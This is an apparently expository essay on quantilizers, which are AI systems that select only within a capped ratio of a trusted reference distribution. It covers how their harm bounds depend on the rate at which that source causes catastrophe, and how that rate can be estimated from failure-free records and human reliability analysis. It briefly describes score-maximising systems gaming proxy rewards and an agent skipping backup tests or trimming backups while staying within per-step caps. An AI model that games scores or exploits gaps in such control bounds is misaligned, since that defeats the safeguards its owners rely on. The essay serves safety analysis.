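# Estimating How Often a Reference Distribution Causes Catastrophe When Catastrophes Are Rare

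## The rate to be estimated and how selection multiplies it

Some proposals for safe AI require a system to stay close to a trusted source of actions, such as the human operators who do a job today or a model that imitates them. We call this source the *reference distribution* because it gives every possible action a probability, which is how often the source would take it. The system may favour the source's actions that score best on its task, but there is a fixed limit on how strongly. The limit protects people only if the reference distribution itself seldom causes a catastrophe, and that rate is hard to estimate because catastrophes are usually too rare to count.

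Such a limit is useful because written rules leave some harms out. One line of research aims at AI systems that provably meet a safety specification, or that meet it with a guaranteed probability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this work as "guaranteed safety by design". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes its three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of an action, a specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves or bounds compliance. The proof covers only the harms that somebody put into the specification. This may be enough for a car that must not hit anything. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the specification would need a very detailed model of the world. People also disagree about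 what counts as harm. Measurable proxies for harm can track it well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises against them. Staying close to what experienced operators do is a way to limit the remaining harms, on the assumption that these people avoid many disasters they would never think to write down.

### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the best-known method of this kind in a 2016 workshop paper. Her *quantilizer* ranks the actions in the reference distribution by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and picks at random within that fraction. With q = 1 it imitates the reference distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches always taking the highest-scoring action in that distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the idea with a large heap of apples,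 one of them rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but a hard search by a flawed criterion may end up choosing the rotten one.

The guarantee takes a few lines to prove, and Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates it. Let D(a) be the probability that the reference distribution takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Actions below the cut-off get Q(a) = 0. Actions above it get exactly D(a)/q, because the quantilizer spreads its whole probability over a fraction q of the original. The action that straddles the cut-off gets what remains, which is at most D(a)/q. So for every action

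Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let h(a) be the harm to expect from action a, any number that is zero or more. Multiply both sides by h(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a).

A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of the reference distribution has at most 1/q times that distribution's expected harm. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's result, puts the limit at ten times for the top 10% and a hundred times for the top 1%.

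A catastrophe is an outcome past a stated threshold of severity, and h(a) can be the probability that action a causes one. The sum Σ D(a)h(a) is then the *base harm rate*, p, which is the probability that one decision drawn from the reference distribution causes a catastrophe. The probability that one decision by the quantilizer causes a catastrophe is at most p/q.

The proof works for any h. The inequality holds for each action separately, whether or not the action is harmful, so it covers even harms that no one has described. Because the result is so general, it gives only a worst-case figure. Harm rises by the full factor 1/q only if all the dangerous actions are in the top-scoring fraction; if harm is unrelated to score, the rate stays at p. The worst case is still plausible. For example, a score that rewards low storage costs will tend to rank deletions highly.

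The *ratio cap* is the largest factor by which selection may raise the probability of any action. For a quantilizer it is 1/q. Its base-2 logarithm is the *bits of selection*, so a cap of 8 is 3 bits. Developers commonly penalise KL divergence when they fine-tune language models. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability under the selecting system and its probability under the reference distribution, weighted by how often the system takes each action. This average can be small even when the ratio for a rare action is very large. If operators would take a ruinous action once in 100 million decisions and the system takes it once in a thousand, the ratio for that action is 100,000, but the KL divergence can be as low as 0.015 bits.

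### Conditions on the bound

The argument works only if harm cannot be negative. Carey's version shows why by splitting what a designer wants into an explicit reward, which the system can score, and an implicit reward, which nobody wrote down. The demonstrations must keep the average implicit loss below some level k. If implicit reward is never positive, a quantilizer's implicit loss is at most k/q. If implicit reward can be as high as c, the bound rises by c(1−q)/q, which is 99c when q = 0.01. This is because the operators' unlisted good habits may have been offsetting their unlisted harms in the average, and selection can keep the harms and drop the habits. If hidden benefits have no ceiling, every strategy other than pure imitation can do arbitrarily badly. Counting catastrophes as events avoids this problem, because a probability is never negative and a good outcome elsewhere cannot cancel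 a catastrophe.

The other condition is that the system takes no action outside the reference distribution. If D(a) is zero, no finite ratio connects the two probabilities, and Carey's restatement of Taylor's theorem puts no limit on the loss. Where actions vary continuously, like a steering angle, each exact action has probability zero. A method that adds an imitation term to the score and then picks the single best action therefore has no guarantee, however heavily it weights imitation.

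Even when both conditions hold, the theorem concerns exact distributions, whereas a real system works from samples and a trained network that approximates Q. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score was a poor proxy for the designer's aim. Systems that maximised the score gamed it in all three. The quantilizers avoided the worst of this gaming, but their record against plain imitation was mixed. In Video Pinball, the only task where the theorem applied, quantilizers trained on 380 human games did somewhat worse than imitation. In Hopper, a simulated hopping robot for which there was no guarantee, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better. The bound limits harm relative to the source but does not guarantee that selection will be useful.

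### The selection budget

Suppose an agent runs a company's servers and makes 10,000 decisions a year, and its owner accepts a 1% chance per year of irreversible data loss. Spread evenly, that allows a one-in-a-million chance per decision, which is the *tolerated harm probability*, d. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same arithmetic for a world model that may be wrong at each step with probability at most ε. The model is then correct at every step of an n-step plan with probability at least (1−ε)^n, which is about 99% when ε is one in a million and n is 10,000.

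The quantilizer stays within the owner's tolerance as long as p/q is no more than d. The *selection budget*, the most bits of selection that the tolerance allows, is therefore

log2(d/p).

If the human operators whom the agent imitates cause irreversible loss in one decision out of 100 million, d/p is 100 and the budget is 6.6 bits, so the agent may choose from the top 1% of what the operators would do. If the true rate is one in 10 million, the budget is 3.3 bits and the agent must choose from the top 10%. At one in a million, the highest rate the owner accepts, the budget is zero and the agent may only imitate. Above that, the operators' own rate exceeds what the owner accepts, and the bound allows no selection.

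At a rate of one in 100 million, a staff making 10,000 decisions a year would lose data about once in 10,000 years. No company can estimate such a rate from its own history, because counting would require about 300 million decisions without a loss. Uncertainty about p reduces the budget further. *Embedded Agency* raises two open questions: where trusted distributions come from, and how to estimate their expected error. It adds that stronger selection seems to improve performance as the risk rises, until a failure that may be sudden.

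### What fixes the rate

People speak of *the* error rate of human operators, but p has no value until someone has settled several things about it.

One of them is the severity threshold. Losing an hour of logs is common and permanently losing a customer's records is rare, so a budget computed from the rate of one doesn't apply to the other. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the societal risk curve, which gives the yearly frequency of adverse events at each magnitude; p is a single point on such a curve, converted to a rate per decision. The threshold also helps with a problem in the whole approach. The bound covers harms that nobody has described, but nobody can estimate the frequency of an undescribed harm. Defining the catastrophe by its outcome mostly solves this, because "irreversible data loss" includes every route to that loss, even those no engineer has imagined.

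The rate can be stated per decision, per hour or per task, as long as d is in the same unit. An operator who makes five decisions an hour, with a rate of one in 100 million per decision, has a rate of one in 20 million per hour and one in 2 million per 50-decision task. In this example, dividing a tolerance per decision by a rate per hour would misstate the budget by more than two bits.

The mix of situations matters at least as much. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only under the same operating conditions. If human drivers grow more aggressive around such cars, the inference may no longer hold. An average over situations can also understate the rate in some of them. Suppose emergencies make up one in fifty of the operators' decisions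 and account for all of their data losses. The rate within emergencies is then fifty times the average, or one in 2 million. Under the same tolerance, an agent that made 10,000 decisions a year in emergencies alone would have a budget of 1 bit, compared with the 6.6 bits calculated from the average rate.

Picking out a situation is a form of selection, and it can use up the selection budget before any ranking by score begins. In *RyanCarey's Shortform*, RyanCarey (2021) writes that a language model that generates human-like text, such as GPT-3, can count as a quantilizer, but one with a very low q, equal to the chance that a human would have written the prompt. A prompt that people would write one time in a million corresponds to a cap of a million, or about 20 bits. Even if the model answers that prompt just as a person would, the situation may be far outside the mix over which anyone measured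 human safety.

Lastly, p depends on the safeguards around the decision. An operator's mistaken deletion is a catastrophe only if the backup also fails. Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to trace how component failures combine. Dalrymple and colleagues recall the standard rule that two redundant parts, each failing independently at a rate of 1/n, fail together at a rate of 1/n². If one decision in 10,000 is a bad deletion and one restore in 10,000 fails, p is one in 100 million. That figure is so low mainly because the two failures are independent. If the same agent also manages the backups, and trims them to save money until one restore in a hundred fails, p rises to one in a million. The budget then falls from 6.6 bits to zero, even though the operators' skill has not changed.

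### Why a cap on each step is not a cap on the task

When a harm comes from a single decision, capping the risk of each decision is enough. For example, 10,000 decisions that each carry a one-in-a-million risk add up to a 1% risk. This requires that the agent's earlier choices don't change how dangerous its later ones are, but in long tasks they often do.

Suppose the operators test the backups each week with probability 0.9, and the agent's score gives no credit for testing. A ratio cap of ten, which is only 3.3 bits, lets the agent skip the test every week, since ten times one tenth is one. It is ordinary for the operators to skip one test, but if each week is independent, the probability that they skip all thirteen in a quarter is one in 10 trillion. After a quarter without a test, the backups may have been broken for months, in which case a deletion that would have been harmless under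 the operators is permanent. The rate p came from people who test their backups, and the agent no longer works in those conditions.

*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the general mathematics. When each state depends only on the previous one, the density ratio between two processes for a whole sequence is the ratio at the start multiplied by the ratio at each step. The logarithms therefore add, and so do bits of selection, so about 6.6 bits on each of 50 decisions permit up to 332 bits on the task. A step that is impossible under the reference distribution is worse, because it leaves the ratio for the whole sequence undefined. MIRI's announcement also reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

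One remedy is to divide the budget among the steps. Over a task of 50 decisions, 6.6 bits come to 0.13 bits each, which means discarding only the worst-scoring 9% of options at every step. Carey instead treats the agent's whole policy for an episode as a single action and applies q to that. The cap then holds for everything the policy does, including combinations of steps. But the reference distribution must then cover complete ways of doing the task, and p must be a rate per task, for which there are fewer examples to count.

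### Harm that a filter can catch

Harmful actions that a filter reliably blocks need not count against the budget. If a program can reliably recognise a command that wipes a disk with no copy elsewhere, the owner can block that command before the agent chooses, and how often operators issue it no longer matters. Only the rate of harms that the filter misses counts. If operators cause irreversible loss once in a million decisions, the agent has no budget. A filter that stops 99% of the harmful commands and passes nearly everything else lowers that rate to one in 100 million, which restores the 6.6 bits.

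The ratio cap also keeps the filter's measured performance relevant. A system that maximises its score without limit may choose exactly the harmful commands that the filter misses, even if they are few. A quantilizer with a cap of 100 makes those commands at most about 100 times more likely than they are among the operators' filtered choices, so a miss rate measured in ordinary operation still gives a bound on how often the quantilizer chooses them.

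Filtering makes the remaining rate harder to estimate. The harmful commands that get through look acceptable in advance to the filter, and quite possibly to a human reviewer with the same information. Inspecting commands will therefore tend to undercount the harmful ones, so a sound estimate has to track what happened afterwards. This is feasible for data loss, because someone eventually asks for the missing records. If a harm goes unnoticed even in hindsight, the quantilizer still multiplies its rate by at most 1/q, but nobody can say what that rate is.

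## What a record without failures can show

Suppose the company in the server example finds no irreversible data loss in its last ten years, or 100,000 operator decisions. Its operators could still lose data. If they did so once in a million decisions on average, a record of that length would be clean about nine times in ten. But the record is evidence against high rates, and we can use statistics to calculate how high the base harm rate p could be before such a record became surprising.

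### The rule of three

Treat every decision as an independent draw from the reference distribution, with the same probability p of catastrophe. One draw is clean with probability 1 − p, so n draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises, and at some rate u it reaches 5%:

(1 − u)^n = 0.05, which gives u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This u is the *upper bound at 95% confidence*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − u) is close to −u when u is small, so u is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100 clean draws, the exact bound is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%, and the two get closer as the record grows. The company's 100,000 clean decisions give a bound of three in 100,000, which is thirty times the highest rate its owner accepts.

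The 95% describes the procedure. If the true rate p is above u, a test of n draws will have no failures at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that p is below u with 95% probability, because that probability also depends on how plausible different values of p were before the test.

The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to records with failures. After k failures in n draws, the upper bound is the rate u at which k or fewer failures would happen with probability 5%:

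Σ C(n,i) u^i (1 − u)^(n−i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of n. For rare events the solution is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. A single catastrophe in a long record therefore raises the bound by 58%, which costs about two thirds of a bit of selection. (Some tables give 3.7/n for a clean record, because they use a two-sided interval that leaves 2.5% at each end.)

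### Bayesian estimates from zero failures

To get a probability distribution for p, one starts with a prior over possible rates and updates it on the record. A uniform prior makes every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, and after n clean draws the mean of the updated distribution is 1/(n + 2). The Jeffreys prior, a common default that puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives a mean of 0.5/(n + 1). For the company's 100,000 decisions, the two means are about one in 100,000 and one in 200,000.

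The two answers are close, but both priors are odd choices for a job that people do every day. Before any data, the uniform prior gives a 99% chance that operators cause a catastrophe in more than one decision in a hundred, and only a one-in-a-million chance that they meet the owner's tolerance. The Jeffreys prior raises the chance of meeting the tolerance to about one in 1,600.

Someone who doesn't even know the order of magnitude might prefer to give equal weight to each factor of ten, from some lowest rate L up to 1. The mean after n clean draws is then approximately

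1 / (n × [ln(1/(nL)) − 0.58])

as long as nL is far below 1. The trouble is L. After a million clean draws, the probability that p is below one in 100 million is 36% if the prior stops at one in a billion. It is 70% if the prior stops at one in a trillion, and 80% at one in a quadrillion. A million draws would almost certainly be clean at any of these tiny rates, so the data can't tell them apart, and each extra factor of ten in the prior adds weight that no observation removes. Dropping the cut-off altogether does not help. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that with no failures the result is then no longer a proper probability distribution and can't be used for prediction.

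### What each bit costs

Selection by k bits keeps within a tolerance d if p is at most d/2^k. With the rule of three, showing this takes

n ≈ 3 × 2^k / d

clean draws, so every further bit doubles the sample. In the server example, d is one in a million. Plain imitation needs 3 million clean decisions, 3 bits need 24 million, and 6.6 bits need 300 million. At 10,000 decisions a year, 3 bits take 2,400 years.

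Operators whose catastrophe rate is one in 8 million, just low enough to justify 3 bits, would also usually fail the test, because 24 million draws at that rate have only a 5% chance of containing no catastrophes. To pass with 90% probability, they would need a rate of about one in 228 million, which is low enough to justify nearly 8 bits. For a good source, a test like this tends to support about five bits fewer than the true rate justifies.

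If the quantilizer itself made 3 million decisions without a catastrophe, that record would bound its catastrophe rate at the tolerance, whatever its ratio cap. But it would have to make those decisions on real servers before anyone knew they were safe. The bound would also stop applying if somebody changed the score, whereas a bound on p covers every score.

### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

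Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 0.1 probability of at least one such failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much testing it would take to measure a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. A system that reliable fails on average once in about 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is still too few for a good estimate. They also considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. Extrapolating from data on one experimental program,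 they found that it would reach the required rate only after 23 bugs were fixed, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. If an observer starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after t hours without failure there is a 50% chance of surviving another t hours. A thousand hours without failure are therefore weak evidence about the next million. In their example, an observer must already give a system a 46% chance of surviving a million hours to reach 50% after a thousand hours without failure, so the test contributes almost nothing. The 46% figure depends on the shape of the prior distribution. A prior from the same family that spreads belief over many more orders of magnitude can start at 25% and still reach 50%. But such a prior has the cut-off problem again, and someone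 would have to defend the weight it puts on extremely low rates.

The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the zero-failure formula and found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars killed people at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

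By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the company's own count, about three fifths of the RAND figure. But they drove those miles on public roads after release, so the record can't help someone who has to decide whether to release them. Makers of such cars also keep updating the software, so earlier miles may not reflect how the current version performs. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the performance of safety-relevant machine learning, still calls it impractical to demonstrate safety by mileage when catastrophes are rare.

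One reply is to count a more common event. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which reduces the driving required to about a million miles. He reasoned that seat belts and air bags will still stop most crashes from killing anyone. The lower figure depends on the share of crashes that are fatal staying the same.

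Testing can also go faster than real use. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test it at ten inputs a second, it needs about 16 days of testing, while a flight controller needs a million years. Human operators can't work at that speed, but a model that imitates them perhaps can. At ten decisions a second, it would produce 24 million draws in four weeks. A person or program must then judge each one. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), returning to their argument after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now about the test equipment and the program that decides which results are correct.

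They also corrected the common misreading that they had set a fixed limit, often given as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, below which no claimed failure rate for software was credible. What an assessor can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

If a record without failures is too short to give enough confidence on its own, the rest has to come from other knowledge. Bishop, Povyakalo, Strigini and other reliability researchers developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to use such knowledge without assuming a full prior that nobody can defend, at first for safety-critical software that had run without failures.

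The assessor states only the prior beliefs she can support, for example "I am 90% confident that p is at most one in 100 million". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and she claims only what follows from the least favourable of them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that as she states her beliefs in more detail, the worst-case conclusion approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer.

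Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove what the least favourable prior looks like when the goal is confidence in an upper bound b. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that p is no higher than some target ε, which lies below b. With a clean record, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest at b, or a hair above it. Any other arrangement would make the good and bad cases easier to tell apart by testing. Her confidence in b after n clean draws is then at least

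θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

Setting this to 95% gives n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (b − ε).

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the RAND question, for a car whose makers aim for a death rate one hundredth of the human rate. An assessor who is 90% confident that the makers met that target needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. In the server example with 3 bits, b is one in 8 million. If ε is one in 100 million, prior confidence of 90% cuts the requirement from 24 million clean decisions to 6.5 million, and prior confidence of 10% raises it to 45 million.

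The method can't support a bound lower than ε, however many draws pass without a failure, because the worst prior puts no weight below ε. An owner whose prior knowledge goes no lower than one in 100 million therefore can't use the method to justify more than 6.6 bits. It also requires more evidence after a failure than the standard priors do. After one death, supporting a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles with 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

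Zhao and colleagues warn against a subtler mistake, taking the worst prior for one question and reusing it for another. Suppose an owner is 95% confident before any test that p is below one in 8 million. He can claim that bound at 95% confidence without any data, but the remaining 5% could be the chance that nearly every decision ends in catastrophe, so the *expected* rate could be as high as one in twenty.

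An earlier theorem that Zhao and colleagues restate gives a separate worst case for the expected rate, and even a modest record lowers it substantially. With 90% prior confidence in a rate of one in 100 million, about 340,000 decisions without a failure, or one year's worth at 34 similar companies, bring the worst-case expected rate down to one in 8 million. A record this short is enough because a source with a very high rate would almost certainly have failed by then, and a source with a slightly high rate adds little to the average.

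This is the most hopeful result for anyone who wants to select from a trusted source, but it depends on the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues would derive such confidence from how similar systems performed over long use, or from proofs about simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops a car. For the servers, the nearest equivalent to such a subsystem is a permission check that blocks permanent deletion. No comparable proof exists for the operators' own judgement, so the figure would have to come from statistics on people in similar jobs or from experts.

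### What breaks the calculation

In all these formulas, n is the number of independent draws under fixed conditions, and real records often contain far fewer independent draws than they appear to. Suppose 24 million clean decisions come from 240 companies, each with its own backup system. If data loss depends mainly on whether the backups work, the independent draws are the 240 systems. By the rule of three, up to 1.25% of such systems may still be faulty.

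*AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks AI agents create in office work, deals with a small version of this problem. Many of its test cases derive from the same source task, so it computes its margins of error by resampling 76 whole tasks instead of individual runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to allow for doubt about whether the tests are independent.

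A record that lacks detail can also mislead. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study logs that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They find that even uses of such logs that seem cautious can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

Conditions also change after the test. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that drives 69 million miles in one city without a failure, just enough to support the claim above, and then moves to a second city. If the assessor is certain that the car is no more dangerous there, it needs no new miles. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if she is 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million needed in the first city because the strong prior belief about the makers'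 target applied only to that city.

Past a certain point, more clean miles in the first city increase the number the car needs in the second, because they make it more plausible that the first city was exceptionally easy. In a similar calculation, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that with 200 clean trials in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raises confidence only from 84% to about 90%, where it levels off. Replacing human operators with an agent also changes the conditions, so the humans' clean record is likewise weaker evidence about the agent.

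The third threat is that the tester decides when to stop by looking at the results. A source whose rate is exactly at the limit should pass only 5% of the time. If the tester extends the test after a first failure until one failure would be acceptable, the chance of passing rises to 7.6%. Allowing a second extension on the same terms raises it to 9.4%, and with unlimited extensions the source eventually passes.

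A clean record is weaker evidence if the count restarts after each failure. A team may trace a data loss to some cause, fix it, and count only the decisions since. If the fixes make no difference, each new attempt has a 5% chance of producing the clean record the team needs, and the team will more likely than not have one by the fourteenth attempt. Fixes can also introduce new faults, as Littlewood and Strigini stress.

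Choosing n before the test begins and reporting every attempt keeps the 5% error rate valid. A Bayesian who updates on the complete record can stop whenever she likes, because her calculation uses only the numbers of draws and failures. But her estimate will also be wrong if someone has discarded the failed runs.

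## Rates from human operator error statistics

Catastrophes that happen once in 100 million decisions are too rare to count, but analysts can count the small mistakes that lead to them. *Human reliability analysis* (HRA) combines the rates of these mistakes into a rate for the accident. Engineers developed it mainly for nuclear power plants, and aviation safety analysts use it too. The server owner who needs prior confidence in the operators before a test begins could try to get it from HRA.

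### Building a rate from small errors

The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann described in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The analyst breaks a task into single actions, such as reading a dial or turning a switch, and looks up a nominal *human error probability* for each action. This probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. For example, THERP's nominal probability of skipping a step in a written procedure is 0.001 if the list is short and the operator ticks off each step, 0.003 if the list is long and the operator ticks off each step, and 0.01 if the list is long and the operator does not.

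Each value comes with an *error factor*, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. A probability of 0.003 with an error factor of 3 could plausibly be as high as 0.009. For routine work with written procedures, the handbook suggests an error factor of 3 for probabilities between 0.001 and 0.01 and 10 for smaller ones, so the smallest probabilities, which matter most for catastrophes, are the least certain.

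The analyst next adjusts each probability for conditions such as stress, time pressure and training. She then draws an event tree, which branches into success and failure at every action. She multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results for the paths that end in the accident. Suppose an operator deleting an old storage volume loses a customer's data only if she selects the wrong volume and also skips the step that confirms a copy exists. If each error has a probability of 0.003 and the errors are independent, she loses the data in about nine out of a million deletions.

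SPAR-H, a simpler method that the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses, has only two nominal error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) defines diagnosis as all the thinking involved, down to simply deciding to act, and action as something like pressing a button. The analyst multiplies each value by factors for eight conditions and adds the two results. The conditions are available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty and work processes. The developers took the factors from THERP where they could and used expert judgement for the rest.

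The adjustments can matter more than the nominal values. In SPAR-H, high stress doubles both probabilities, and poor training multiplies diagnosis errors by 10 and action errors by 3. A poorly trained operator in a stressful outage therefore has a diagnosis error probability of 0.2 and an action error probability of 0.006. Her total is about 20%, compared with 1.1% under nominal conditions. When several bad conditions would push a probability N above 1, SPAR-H replaces the simple product with

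N × S / [N × (S − 1) + 1],

where S is the product of the factors. With N = 0.01 and S = 1,000, this gives 0.91 instead of 10.

HEART, another common method, starts from generic types of task instead of single actions. The analyst chooses one of a few types and raises its nominal error probability according to how strongly she thinks each adverse condition applies.

### When safeguards fail together

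Safeguards stop most operator errors from causing a catastrophe, so the catastrophe rate is lower than the error rate. Suppose an operator enters a wrong deletion once in 1,000 decisions, and two further checks each miss it one time in 100. If all three failures are independent, the base harm rate p is one in 10 million. The server owner tolerates a rate of one in a million, so the selection budget is 3.3 bits.

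Safeguards that rely on people often fail because of the same mistake that led to the original action. An operator may delete a volume because she wrongly believes the customer has moved to another system. Because she believes this, she will also click through the confirmation prompt, and a colleague who reads her note will probably approve the deletion too.

THERP handles this with five levels of dependence. If a safeguard fails with probability N on its own, its probability of failing after the previous failure is

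- N for zero dependence,
- (1 + 19N)/20 for low dependence,
- (1 + 6N)/7 for moderate dependence,
- (1 + N)/2 for high dependence,
- 1 for complete dependence.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five as a + (1 − a)N, where a is the degree of dependence and takes the values 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. Applied to both checks in the example, the formulas give:

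| Dependence | Chance that each check fails | Catastrophe rate per decision | Selection budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1% | 1 in 10 million | 3.3 bits |
| Low | 6% | 1 in 280,000 | none |
| Moderate | 15% | 1 in 44,000 | none |
| High | 50.5% | 1 in 3,900 | none |
| Complete | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | none |

High dependence makes the catastrophe about 2,500 times as likely as independence does, a difference of 11 bits. Even low dependence removes the whole budget. Making the checks more reliable helps little, because the low-dependence formula never gives a failure probability below 1/20. Two checks that would never fail on their own would still reduce the rate by a factor of only 400, so the operator would have to enter wrong deletions less than once in 2,500 decisions to meet the owner's tolerance.

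Analysts disagree about which level of dependence to assume. In THERP, the analyst assumes dependence between small steps within a task unless independence can be justified. Whaley and colleagues argue that dependence between whole tasks is the exception. They want the analyst to identify a mistaken belief that could last from one task to the next, for example because feedback is missing or misleading. New information can correct the belief and break the dependence. NRC has since developed a model along similar lines for examining how a first failure changes the situation in which people act next.

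Yang and Park note that the five levels of dependence in the formulas never had a documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park made preliminary estimates of dependence from students who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. They used students because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. In the eight pairs of actions they give as examples, the degree of dependence ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, out of 12 to 16 trials, so the true values could be quite different. In their wider analysis, actions on different parts of the display were less dependent, which suggests that a check on a separate screen may be more useful than a second prompt on the same one.

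### How well the predictions hold up

The most ambitious test of these methods used a full-scope nuclear control room simulator in Halden, Norway. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) reports that fourteen licensed crews each faced an easy and a hard version of two accidents, a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. Thirteen teams of analysts used various HRA methods to predict how often crews would fail at particular actions. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance did not see the predictions.

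With the highest and lowest predictions for each action excluded, predictions for the same action typically differed by a factor of about 10 in the water-supply accidents and up to about 100 in the tube ruptures. A factor of 100 is 6.6 bits, enough to use up the largest budget in the server example. No method's predictions were consistently high or low, so an owner can't ensure a cautious estimate by choosing a particular method.

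Taken together, the predictions ranked the hardest actions roughly correctly, but many of the error probabilities predicted for those actions were too low. In the hard version of the tube rupture, in which some radiation indicators also failed, 7 of 14 crews did not manage to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator, although all 14 did in the easy version. NRC found that some analysts had correctly listed what would make an action difficult without raising their probabilities to match. Others had treated diagnosis as finished once the crew chose a procedure, although the crews had to keep interpreting the situation as they followed it.

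The study also tested the dependence formulas and found their predictions too pessimistic. In the hard water-supply accident, faulty level readings misled the crews, and 7 of the 10 crews with usable runs started emergency cooling too late to keep the steam generators from drying out. All seven still started it in time to prevent damage to the reactor core. High dependence implies that each crew had a 50% chance of failing again, which would make seven successes less than 1% likely. Moderate dependence would produce the same result about a third of the time, so the result is evidence against high dependence but not against the lower levels. NRC suggests that new information from the plant helped crews recover, an effect that THERP tends to miss because it focuses on features such as "same crew" and "same location".

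However, a test with 14 crews can check only large probabilities. When no crew failed, the study's 90% interval for the true error probability ran from about one in 10,000 to 13%. NRC designed a follow-up at a U.S. plant simulator to address the first study's limitations, and the results largely agreed with the earlier findings.

One larger data set comes from simulator examinations for licensed operators, in which NRC counted 45 failures in 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1%. NRC declined to draw conclusions about real accidents from this result. SACADA, an NRC database, collects results from simulator training, and the Korean programme HuREX extracts error data from full-scope simulators. NRC also combines such records with data from other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. These programmes can improve the nominal values for common errors, but they are much less able to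 check very small nominal values. Under the rule of three, supporting a bound of one in 100,000 requires 300,000 attempts at the same kind of action without an error.

### The lowest value analysts accept

Multiplying small probabilities can produce implausibly low estimates. Whaley and colleagues illustrate this with heart attacks, which kill men in their forties at a rate of about one in a million per hour. If an analyst calculates that an operator will fail with a probability of one in a million, the operator's sudden death is as likely a cause as everything in the analyst's model combined. Many other unusual causes also matter at that level. They therefore suggest never assigning a single error a probability below one in 100,000. For errors made after an accident has begun, they expect most probabilities to fall between one in ten and one in 10,000, and they associate much lower rates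 only with highly repetitive and skilled work, such as dismantling weapons.

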